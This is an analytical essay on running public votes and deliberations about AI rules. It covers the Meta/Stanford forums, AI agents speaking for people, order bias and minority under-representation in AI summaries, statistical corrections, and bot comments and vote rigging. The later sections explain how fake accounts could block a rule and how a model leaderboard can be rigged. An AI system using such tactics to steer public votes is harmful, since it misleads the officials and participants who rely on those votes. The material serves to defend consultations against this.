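The best evidence on discussing AI rules probably comes from a forum that Meta held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab over a weekend in October 2023. Members of the public in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered proposals about how chatbots should behave. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked by video in small groups, and questioned panels of experts. Software ran the groups, queuing speakers and prompting people who had said nothing. A control group answered the same surveys before and after the weekend without the briefing or discussions. Meta used the format again in October 2024 for questions about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

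*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the official results for 2023. People rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). For each country, the table shows the proposal on which participants' ratings changed most compared with the control group.

| Country | Proposed rule | Participants | Controls | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
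| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

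The American result would have changed the outcome of a vote. Before the forum, 44% of US participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it. But Americans who had not taken part in a discussion also became less favourable, by 0.37 points, more than a third of the participants' shift. Comparing only the participants' answers before and after the forum would therefore overstate the effect of the discussion.

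The German result is weaker than it looks. Participants started 0.70 points below the controls and ended 0.31 above them, but about half of the net shift came from the controls' falling support. The two German groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before any discussion, when chance alone would produce about two. One possible reason is that people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots differ from those willing to complete a survey. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey.

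Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. So the forum changed opinion on some rules, but on most the researchers could not distinguish the change among participants from the change among controls.

Meta announced shifts in perspective of up to 20.5%. In the official results, 20.5 percentage points is the largest gain on a knowledge question, which asked what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The largest changes in support for or opposition to a rule seem to be around 16 points. The gain in knowledge suggests that people were learning as well as being influenced by the mood of their group. They could have learned from the briefing, the experts or one another. They could also have learned by trying the technology, since the share of US participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% in the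 meantime.

### Who agrees with whom

An average shift in opinion doesn't show whether people changed their minds separately or shifted together. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Polarization* by reanalysing the answers of 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls to 44 questions. They checked whether, of any two people, the one who liked a rule more before the discussion still liked it more afterwards.

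Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of people:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that keep their order}-\text{pairs that reverse it}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It equals 1 if no pair reverses and is about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Suppose four people discuss a rule in two rooms, and consider two ways their ratings might change.

| Person | Room | Before | After, first possibility | After, second possibility |
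|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finn | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gita | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Hugo | 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Four people make six pairs. In the first possibility, the extreme ratings move toward the middle and everyone keeps their rank, so the rank correlation is 6/6 = 1. In the second, Finn and Gita swap places, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The final ratings are 2, 4, 5 and 7 either way, so the two possibilities can't be told apart by the average or the spread.

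Goyal and colleagues also analysed an earlier Meta forum, held in 2022, in which 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual worlds.

| Median across questions | 2023, discussed | 2023, control | 2022, discussed | 2022, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, before and after | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| Change in variance | −9.3% | −5.8% | −4.0% | −6.8% |
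| Questions on which variance rose | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 |

In 2023 the rank correlation was lower among participants than among controls on 41 of the 44 questions, tied on two and higher on one. The same people answered all 44 questions, so these are not 44 separate tests. In the 2022 forum, the correlation was lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions.

The effect is also smaller than the consistency suggests. The rank correlation was 0.385 without discussion, which means that about 31 of every 100 pairs reversed their order, and 0.327 with discussion, which means that about 34 did. Discussion therefore added roughly three reversals per hundred pairs. It may be more striking that people in the control group, who only answered the same questions twice, changed places almost a third of the time. This supports the suspicion that many participants don't have a settled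 opinion on AI rules for anyone to influence.

Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement, at least when people first receive balanced materials. Participants' answers converged more than the controls' did in 2023 but less in 2022, when disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions.

Discussion gave people opinions they had lacked. In 2023, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed among controls. In a Polis vote this would matter even if nobody changed sides, because a pass lowers group-aware consensus as much as a disagreement does. Suppose 84% of each opinion group agree with a rule, 9.2% pass and the rest disagree. If passes fall to 5.9% and the newly decided people split as the others did, agreement rises to 87%, enough to clear the 2023 cut-off. Rules on unfamiliar subjects would probably gain most, since they have the most undecided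 voters.

### Reconsideration or conformity

Goyal and colleagues take the change in participants' rank order as a sign that people genuinely reconsidered their positions. They argue that if people were only conforming, everyone would move towards the average and keep their rank.

That argument depends on everyone conforming to the same average. In the second possibility in the table, each person moves halfway to the average of their own room without reconsidering anything. Eva and Gita share a room with an average of 3, and Finn and Hugo share one with an average of 6. The ranks still change, and the variance falls by almost half. The 2023 results also combine lower rank correlation with greater convergence, so conformity to different small groups could explain both.

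Real participants joined up to four sessions and could meet different people each time, so conformity would not have separated them as neatly as it did Eva and Hugo, but each person would still have heard a different mix of opinions. The calculation also appears to pool the four countries. If Germans moved up on a question and Brazilians didn't, many German–Brazilian pairs would switch order even if every German had moved by the same amount.

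Comparing pairs from the same room with pairs from different rooms would better test whether people simply conformed to their room. In the example, both same-room pairs keep their order, and the only reversal is between people who never met. Conformity would be a good explanation for Meta's results if nearly all the extra reversals were between rooms, and a poor one if reversals were just as common within rooms. Even in the first case, a room might have moved together because somebody in it made an excellent argument. Goyal and colleagues don't report this comparison. Until someone does, the reshuffling shows only that discussion did more than pull everyone towards a single middle.

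### What people heard and how they moved

The Meta transcripts don't match the survey questions closely enough to connect what people heard with how their opinions changed, so Goyal and colleagues used a separate US deliberation, *Shaping Our Future*, which involved 38 post-secondary institutions in 2021. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, such as a wealth tax and electing the president by national popular vote. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2).

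A one-unit rise in the average support people expressed in a room went with a 1.60-point shift in the room's average opinion, on the scale from 0 to 10. A full unit is a big difference, about the gap between a room where every statement is neutral and one where every statement is in favour. On average, 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal, and their opinions also moved with the discussion, by 1.19 points per unit.

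These figures don't show that supportive talk caused the shift, because rooms weren't randomly assigned to hear it. The first survey came before the briefing materials, so someone persuaded by the briefing would have spoken in favour of the proposal and then rated it higher, even if the discussion had no effect on her. Ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings could also produce supportive talk followed by rising support. This would happen if a room's members happened to rate the proposal lower than usual in the first survey, then expressed their usual views in the discussion and the later survey.

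The silent participants are better evidence, since they contributed nothing to the discussion that their ratings followed. But they read the same briefing as the speakers, and it may have convinced both groups in the same room. The event also had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much opinions would have changed without discussion.

People seem to have responded to more than the number of voices on each side. Support was associated with a larger shift when speakers justified their views better. With one extra point on a five-point justification scale, the figure rose from 1.60 to about 2.07. Whether the statements contained new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues conclude that well-reasoned arguments carry more weight, but their scale measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes". A moving story about one unusual case would have scored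 well, and it could mislead participants about what a rule would usually do.

### Sending an AI agent instead

When an AI agent discusses on a person's behalf, she doesn't take part in the discussion herself. In Google DeepMind's study of such agents, Anthis and colleagues had agents represent invented people in 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each one, five agents discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities on a subject such as deepfakes, while another model drafted the budget and revised it after each round. The researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions and its place in the speaking order.

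Influence was measured by how closely the final budget matched the one the represented person wanted. Suppose she wanted to split the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each. The budgets differ by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100.

Agents had more influence if they posted later in the round, wrote longer messages, cooperated less, or stated exact percentages. A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations among Google's models, shows how much each factor mattered.

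| Difference between agents | Gain in match, in points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 |
| Stating exact percentages | 2.5 |
| Posting fifth instead of first | 1.75 |

The first row compares how closely a person matched her own group with how closely she matched groups where she had no agent. The effect of an agent's wordiness could therefore be more than half as large as the effect of having an agent at all. Exaggerating a person's wishes helped no more than stating them accurately, which is mildly reassuring, but anyone can tell an agent to write more and concede less. About 80% of participants in a later experiment were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

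Participants who posted late had an advantage, whereas in a cascade the first voters matter most. The advantage probably arose because the drafting model revised the budget just after reading the last message. The rule for turning discussion into a decision can favour early or late speakers, so a convener can't assume that speaking early always helps.

The agents also agreed too easily when the task was closer to writing an AI constitution. Anthis and colleagues asked them to write rules for groups of AI agents, and all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest point the process allowed because the agents had already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' lists, but also in 69% of lists from groups they had no part in, so much of their satisfaction did not come from being represented in the group. The researchers switched to budgets because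 dividing a fixed sum forces a real disagreement, unlike writing a list of agreeable sentences.

The 746 real people in the experiment described earlier changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. Some of each change is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group answered twice without a discussion or an agent in between. The 1.5-point gap is statistically significant but small, and it has more than one possible cause. For example, the agent interviewed people before representing them, and explaining their views may have made them less willing to change them.

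The smaller change may suit a convener who wants the vote to record independent opinion, since agents might let a group explore a rule without moving its members as much. But a person who stays away may never hear the argument that would have changed her mind, which is a drawback if the vote should record informed opinion. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion and 6.9 when they sent an agent. One complained that the agent had been "steamrolled".

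### Group statements and summaries written by AI

AI can also mediate between people who never talk to one another. The Habermas Machine uses a group's written opinions to draft statements its members might accept, then revises the statements in response to criticism. In 2024 experiments by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, participants often preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, as Anthis and colleagues note. Participants' views also tended to converge.

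Members of such a group don't have to disagree face to face, which removes one reason to conform. But a member who reads a statement of the group's common ground learns what the others are likely to accept, much as she would from a running vote count. People may have converged because the text persuaded them or because they took it for the majority's view, and whether they like the text doesn't show which. A convener could learn more by giving the same statement to two sets of participants, telling one that it came from their group and the other that it came from a single person.

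The order in which a model receives people's comments may also affect how it summarizes them. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that AI summaries of several articles resembled the first article most. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found some bias related to the order of speakers in debate summaries from every model it tested except GPT-5. If participants read such a summary before voting, whoever commented first could gain an advantage that no voter would notice.

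The evidence closest to a public vote comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied summaries of short opinions from thousands of Americans on ten public questions. Its first version listed sensitivity to input order among the weaknesses of AI summaries, but the revised version of March 2026, which tested two models on up to 1,000 comments, found no meaningful effect of order. This may not conflict with the order bias found in summaries of a few long articles, since the first article makes up a large part of what the model reads, while the first of 1,000 short comments is a tiny part. Order bias is therefore a bigger risk when a convener summarises a handful of speeches than when she summarises a thousand comments.

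Zhu and colleagues found that summaries represented minority opinions less well. They asked 1,000 people for their opinion on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI would change life. Each person also said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. A model trained on human judgements then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores for people who saw themselves as a minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. These scores are only a rough guide, as their correlation with people's own judgements was about 0.48, but the gap appeared for every summarising model tested. Choosing a better model may not help much, because the best and worst of the 18 that the team compared differed by only about 0.07 in overall quality.

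In a vote on AI rules, a voter who reads a summary that omits the objection 8% of participants raised will vote as if nobody had raised it, and the recorded agreement will look stronger than it is.

### Comparing the remedies

Of these remedies, only a private vote before discussion records an opinion that the discussion can't influence. Anthis and colleagues interviewed people first for a related reason. They followed older group methods that collect individual opinions before anyone speaks, so that the first view expressed doesn't set the direction. But a private first vote doesn't make the second vote any more independent, and the Meta controls show that discussion doesn't account for all of the difference between the two.

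Random groups prevent like-minded people from gathering and pushing one another to extremes. They also limit the effect of luck, because a persuasive speaker in one of a hundred rooms can sway only that room. But conformity can still change the overall result, depending on the type of question. When Eva and the others moved towards their rooms' averages, the overall average stayed at 4.5. In an agree-or-disagree vote, people who conform join their room's majority instead, which can change the overall share who agree.

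Suppose 60% of people would support a rule when voting alone, and a convener randomly assigns participants to rooms of eight. About 59% of the rooms will have a majority in favour, 17% will have a majority against, and 23% will be evenly split. If everyone votes with their room's majority and the split rooms stay split, support rises from 60% to 71%, even though the rooms were assigned at random. Real participants conform much less than this, so the true effect would be smaller, but it would still increase support for every rule that a majority already favours.

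Small discussion groups also put rare opinions at a disadvantage. If one person in ten holds a view, 43% of groups of eight will have nobody who holds it, and another 38% will have just one person, who would have to defend it alone. If the convener knows the argument for that view, they can include it in everyone's briefing materials.

Assigning people to groups at random also lets the convener check, with little extra work, whether people placed among supporters of a rule moved further towards it than people placed among opponents. Group members cast their first private votes before the discussion, so those votes can't be a result of it. This comparison therefore avoids the main weakness of the *Shaping Our Future* analysis.

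Rotating the speaking order addresses a smaller problem than limiting message length. In the DeepMind experiment, the difference between first and last place in the order was 1.75 points, about half the estimated effect of long messages. A single random order gives everyone an equal chance of the best place, but one person then keeps it, so changing the order each round is fairer. Limiting length would probably do more. The Stanford platform that hosted Meta's forum gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time, though a confident person can rejoin the queue while others stay silent. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent to a fixed number of turns, which would solve that problem, but they haven't tested it on AI rules, and apparently nobody else has either.

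A convener can easily check whether the order of comments affects a summary by repeating it with the comments in a different order each time and comparing the results. None of the three summary studies appears to have tested this as a remedy. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* found that summarising in stages, first in small batches and then across the batches, reduced order bias, while a change to the prompt did not. Batches may also suit public comments because summaries stopped improving once the input passed about 100 opinions in a study by Zhu and colleagues.

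How the convener combines the repeated summaries matters more than how many she makes. Suppose each summary has a 30% chance of including a minority objection, whatever order the comments are in. Across ten summaries, the chance that at least one includes it is 97%, but the chance that more than half do is under 5%. Keeping only the points that most summaries share would therefore remove the order bias but make the objection less likely to appear than in a single summary. A person should instead read every point that appears in any summary and check it against the original comments.

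If a convener holds private votes before and after a discussion, as suggested earlier, the most sensible format for the discussion is randomly assigned rooms with short speaking turns. But far fewer people will talk than will vote. Meta's polling firm interviewed about 16,300 people to get 1,545 participants, or 9%. If only the second vote counts, the kind of people who show up for discussions will decide the rules, so the convener should collect the first vote from everyone she recruits and publish it beside the second.

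## Measuring and correcting the influence in a vote

Publishing two votes side by side shows that opinions changed, but not that other participants caused the change, since some people answer differently the second time whatever happens in between. To find the cause, a convener has to compare people who saw others' opinions with similar people who didn't. She has to set up both groups before voting opens, because later analysis can't supply a missing comparison group.

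### Comparing voters who saw different things

The first step is to randomly assign some voters to an independent group, like the one in the Music Lab experiment, that sees no counts, maps or comments. Both groups should vote on the same closed list of rules, shown in random order. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, seeing the counts, maps or comments changed people's answers or made some of them leave early.

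An independent arm can't detect influences that both arms share, such as the wording of the seed statements. It also can't show which part of the display mattered. And because people who see a running count influence one another in a single chain, different early voters might have pushed the same rule down instead of up. One comparison therefore measures the display's effect only in this vote.

Parallel worlds can measure that luck, as they did for songs and political opinions, but they need many participants. Splitting the 1,002 participants of the 2023 public vote into eight worlds would have left about 17 votes per statement in each. Support for a rule that 85% of people favor would then typically differ by 12 percentage points between two worlds by chance alone. If everyone voted on the same 20 rules, each rule would get about 125 votes per world, and the typical difference due to chance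 would fall to about 4.5 points. A convener with a thousand participants can therefore use parallel worlds to study a few rules, but not a whole constitution.

An easier step is to randomise what each person sees on each statement. The software might show the count on a random half of the statements, so that each participant's votes with the count can be compared with her votes without it. It could also show the true votes of ten randomly chosen earlier participants. Those votes will sometimes be more favourable than the full count and sometimes less, which gives the convener the same kind of random variation as adding false upvotes, without deceiving anyone. This design detects the immediate effect on a single vote. It misses most of the slow build-up from one voter to the next, and it probably understates the effect, because someone who has seen the count on one statement can guess how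 people voted on similar ones.

The convener also needs a log of what each person saw and when. Bakshy and Eckles (2013) point out in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* that an experiment can change the average response simply by changing which items people see. With a log, the convener can compare answers to the same rule, and so distinguish a change in opinions from a change in which rules people saw. But the log doesn't show whether a person looked at the count on the screen or believed it.

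### How many votes it takes

Suppose a running count raises agreement with a rule from 85% to 88%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of votes needed in each arm is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.85\times0.15+0.88\times0.12\,]}{(0.88-0.85)^2}\approx 2{,}030.$$

The 2023 vote collected about 139 votes per statement, or about 70 in each of two equal arms. That is enough to detect only a rise from 85% to about 98% or more, which is far larger than expected. Reaching 2,030 votes per arm on all 275 statements would take about 29,000 people casting 38 votes each. Testing only the 40 rules closest to the cut-off would take about 4,060 people, each voting on all 40.

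A smaller process has to pool its statements and test whether agreement rose on average. Half of the 2023 votes is about 19,100, but those votes came from only about 500 people, and some people agree with nearly everything. In Gelauff's Polis data, a quarter of participants agreed with fewer than 47% of the statements they voted on and another quarter with more than 78%, although these participants were in different conversations. If the arm that sees the display happens to get more of the agreeable people, the display will seem to have raised agreement.

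The standard adjustment divides the number of votes by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of votes per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With 38 votes each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 4.7, so 19,100 votes are worth about 4,050 independent ones. That would still be enough to detect an average rise of three points. If the correlation were above about 0.23, it would not be. Showing the count on a random half of each person's statements avoids most of this loss, because an agreeable person then raises agreement on both sides of the comparison.

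Votes also cluster by statement, since most people who vote on a popular statement agree with it. This matters little if each statement appears equally often in both arms and displaying a count affects all statements alike, but a count will probably affect some more than others. Bakshy and Eckles tested several statistical methods on Facebook data by comparing groups that had received identical treatment, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Allowing for clustering by person was often enough. They conclude that experiments with real effects may also need to allow for clustering by item. An analyst can do this by repeatedly resampling both people and statements.

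People in the influenced arm can still affect one another, a problem Bakshy and Eckles explicitly set aside. If the convener wants to generalise to other votes, the right unit of analysis is the whole group of voters who can influence one another, and an experiment with one influenced arm has only one such group.

A pooled test also can't identify which rules changed. Testing each of the 275 rules separately would give about 14 false alarms at the 5% level even if the display had no effect. It is better to test whether the two arms would have produced different constitutions. The convener can list the rules each arm would have adopted, count those that appear on only one list, and repeat this a thousand times after randomly reassigning people to arms. If the real lists differ more than almost all of the reshuffled ones, the display probably affected the result.

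The reshuffled lists will differ quite a lot from one another. With 139 votes divided between two opinion groups like those of 2023, sampling error in a rule's group-aware consensus score is about 0.05. A three-point rise in agreement in both groups raises the score by about as much. A rule whose true score was 0.70, the 2023 median, therefore had about a one in three chance of reaching the cut-off by luck. If influence had raised agreement by three points, its chance would have been about 70%. Influence of that size could change many places on the list, but nobody could tell from one finished list which rules had gained from influence and which from luck.

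### Correcting the votes afterwards

Analysts can reduce some distortions after the vote by giving more weight to people who were less likely to see a statement. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, developed this approach for film ratings, where people mostly rate what they expect to like. Applied to a proposed rule, it gives

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i y_i/P_i}{\sum_i 1/P_i},$$

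where *yᵢ* is 1 if voter *i* agreed and 0 otherwise, and *Pᵢ* is the chance that this voter would see the rule and vote on it.

Suppose 600 people vote during the week and 400 at the weekend, when a campaign group has sent its supporters to the site. The software happens to show one rule mostly at the weekend.

| | Weekday | Weekend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
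| Chance of voting on the rule | 10% | 50% | |
| Votes cast | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Agree votes | 54 | 120 | 174 |
| Agree votes divided by that chance | 540 | 240 | 780 |

In the raw count, 174 of 260 voters agreed, or 67%. The rate was 90% among weekday voters and 60% among weekend voters. Each weekday vote stands for ten people and each weekend vote for two, so weighting the votes by those numbers gives 78%, the expected result if all 1,000 people had voted.

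Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a set of film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings artificially, so they knew the right answer, and then hid all but about 5% of the ratings. They compared two flawed sets of predictions, with true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. Without weights, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked much better. With weights, the estimates matched the true errors. A Polis vote with a long list of statements can be just as sparse, but the test was unusually favourable because the researchers had themselves set each rating's chance of staying visible.

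Weighting fails if some people had no chance of seeing the rule, such as those who left before moderators approved it, because they cast no votes on it to weight. Weighting becomes unreliable if the chance was tiny. If weekday participants had had a 1% chance, about six votes would have stood for 600 people, and the typical error would have risen from 2.7 points to about 7.5.

Weighting also fails if the analyst has the wrong chances of exposure. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) explains that the method is guaranteed to be unbiased only with the true chances. An analyst can roughly reconstruct them in Polis from its routing formula, but only if she knows which version of the software was running. Even with the true chances, weighting corrects only for exposure. If weekend voters disagreed because they saw a running count, the weighted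 result still includes their votes with no discount for that influence.

Pollsters use similar weights to make a sample resemble the population. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a warning that this works only if, within each weighting category, the people who respond resemble those who don't. A convener who weights by age and region must assume that young people who spend twenty minutes on AI rules think like young people who ignore the invitation.

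Another approach is to estimate the missing votes. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) traces them to people coming and going, to lists that grow during the process, and to lists too long for anyone to finish. Predicting votes from the answers of people who voted similarly can in principle fill all of these gaps, including the vote of someone who left before a rule was added. But many participants cast few votes on which to base a prediction. In public Polis data, *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) found that often up to a third of voters had responded to only one statement, frequently their own.

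Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested a range of prediction methods on 14 consultations from three platforms, including Polis. They hid some of the votes people had cast, predicted them, and checked both the individual predictions and the resulting approval rates. Methods that predicted individual votes well often misstated how much support a proposal had. Differences in accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in how often approval rates that included the predicted votes were statistically plausible.

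They also looked at each proposal's worst-predicted group, such as an age group or a political camp. On average, even the best method misstated that group's approval by about 22 percentage points. Choosing the worst group raises this number, but group-aware consensus is sensitive to this kind of error. More votes from each person improved the individual predictions but hardly changed the accuracy of the estimated approval rates.

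The test of approval rates also has a weakness, because Lequeu and colleagues count a completed rate as plausible if it is close to the rate among cast votes. If the software had shown a rule mainly to its opponents, as in the weekend example, a method that corrected for this would fail the test. Their results are still a good reason not to let predicted votes decide which rules enter a constitution. The 2023 process scored rules on cast votes only, so its filled-in votes could affect the list only through the opinion groups. Prediction also can't remove herding, because a model trained on influenced votes reproduces that influence in its predictions.

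A third check compares early voters with late ones. If agreement with a rule rises from 80% in the first hundred votes to 88% in the last hundred, herding is one explanation, but the late voters may be different kinds of people, or news may have broken in between. Inviting people in random order removes most of the difference between early and late voters, but it doesn't remove the effect of news. The check can also miss herding. If the first ten of 1,000 votes determine how everyone else votes, agreement will be flat across the remaining 990, as it would be if nobody had influenced anyone.

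### Combining public votes with a few private ones

These corrections use only the votes that people cast in the ordinary process. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small number of private votes and using them to work out how people influence one another. Its intended setting is a meeting where a show of hands is quick but distorted by that influence, and where people would answer honestly in private interviews, but interviewing everyone is expensive.

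In their model, each person has a private value for every option, and what she expresses in public is a weighted average of her own value and everyone else's:

$$v=Au.$$

Here *u* lists the private values, *v* lists the public ones, and each row of the matrix *A* holds the weights one person gives to herself and the others. The weights are positive and add up to 1. One of the paper's examples has an influencer and a follower, with

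$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The influencer gives 90% of the weight to her own opinion and 10% to the follower's, while the follower gives 60% to the influencer's opinion and 40% to her own. Suppose the influencer privately prefers rule X to rule Y by one unit and the follower prefers Y by one unit, so *u* = (1, −1). In public, the influencer prefers X by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the follower also prefers X, by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because the model includes some randomness in how preferences become votes, the follower would choose X in about 55% of public votes but only 27% of private ones.

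Anyone who knows *A* can reverse the calculation to recover the follower's private preference, which is −2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = −1. The reversal also multiplies errors, so if her public preference is off by 0.1, the estimate of her private one is off by 0.3.

Adachi and colleagues prove that private votes are necessary unless everyone privately has the same favourite. Without them, no method of adding up public preferences, within the broad class they consider, finds the right winner under every possible pattern of influence. Their procedure therefore asks people to compare two options publicly, and asks for the same comparison in private while its estimate of their private preferences is still too uncertain. It estimates *A* from the differences between the public and private answers. Private votes become a smaller share of the total as voting continues.

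This depends on strong assumptions. Private votes have to be free of influence, which rules out people who have already heard the discussion. The pattern of influence must stay the same over time and across options, so a follower has to defer as much when voting on torture as when voting on politeness. The public and private votes together must contain enough information to identify *A*. The organiser also has to decide in advance how to balance the average person's wishes against those of the worst-off.

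The tests don't show whether real groups behave this way. The four tasks the paper calls "real-world" are simulations of three or four people choosing, for example, an office temperature or a hotel. The researchers wrote the preferences, using real data for some tasks, and set the influence matrix. The procedure found good options with fewer private votes than the simpler versions they compared it with. Since the simulated people followed *v* = *Au* exactly, this shows that the method works when its model is true.

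A vote like the one in 2023 is also far too large for the full model. With 1,002 participants, *A* would have about a million entries, but the whole process collected only 38,252 votes to estimate them from. People in such a vote react to the total rather than to particular participants, so a convener could replace the matrix with a single number for how strongly the total influences them. A small independent arm would be enough to estimate that number.

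Subtracting the same average shift from every rule would not change the ranking, so a useful correction has to estimate how much each rule gained. That again requires roughly 2,000 votes per rule in each arm, unless the convener can assume that influence follows a simple pattern. If she has enough private votes to check that assumption thoroughly, she could use those votes directly.

### Fake accounts and coordinated voting

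Social influence in a vote can arise by accident, but someone who wants a particular rule in an AI constitution can also create it on purpose by adding early votes that real participants will see and follow.

The largest recent example of fake responses comes from a UK government consultation in October 2023 on smoking and youth vaping. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots sent 76% of the responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses. All but two of those answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of that group opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

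Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore could not check the department's flagging of responses or find out who was responsible for the attack. The responses contained no free text, so a simple script could have produced them, though some press reports describe the senders as AI bots. The attack was easy to spot, but a more careful attacker could have varied the answers and written comments.

In California, an AI-powered advocacy platform generated more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by GovTech. The regional air-quality board rejected the proposal 7 to 5, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call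 on California Attorney General* (2026), which carries a statement by groups that supported the proposal. Three such replies don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some may have come from real residents who let the platform write for them, which would be coordination rather than impersonation.

The responses in both cases went to officials, so neither case shows herding among voters. But the California board may have been swayed by what looked like public opinion, and a participant who sees a running count could be swayed in a similar way.

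Votes on AI systems are also easy to manipulate. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. The attacks worked much better when they manipulated votes on every comparison, not only those involving the attacker's own model. A vote on AI rules has the same weakness if the convener selects rules by rank, because voters can help a favourite just below the cut-off by disagreeing with the rules just above it.

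Group-aware consensus protects small groups, but it also makes a rule particularly easy to block, because a few accounts inside a small group have a lot of power over the score. Suppose 81 of 90 voters in the larger group agree with a rule, and 44 of 49 in the smaller one. The rule scores 0.786, which is above the 2023 cut-off. If five fake accounts join the smaller group by voting as its members do on other rules, and then disagree with this one, the score falls to 0.716 and the rule drops off the list.

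Standard Polis offers little protection because it recognises participants by a browser cookie. Someone who clears the cookie can vote again as a new participant. Gelauff dropped two Polis conversations from his collection because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

The usual defence is to give each verified person a single credential. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes how this could work for a fixed group of eligible people. A registrar checks each person's identity and issues the credential, and a separate collector rejects any serial number it has already seen. Because the two are separate, the registrar doesn't see the votes and the collector doesn't need the names, so people can still answer anonymously. The 2023 process had some of this protection because a survey company recruited the participants, though such panels can also contain fake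 members.

Identity checks don't stop real people from voting as a bloc. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tests whether a site can recognise malicious voters from their pattern of votes, and considers requiring a puzzle that is hard for software before each vote. Commercial services solve such puzzles for a fee, so the puzzles make an attack more expensive but don't prevent it. Having to solve 38 of them would also drive away many honest participants. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified logins and checks for people whose votes always help the same model, but acknowledges that manipulation is hard to detect when many users share the work or manipulate only some of their votes.

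Checks meant to catch hired voters could also exclude sincere people from a vote on AI rules. A participant who cares deeply about free speech may vote for every rule that protects it, as a hired participant would. The convener should therefore publish the tests for excluding votes before voting opens, and report the results with and without the excluded votes.

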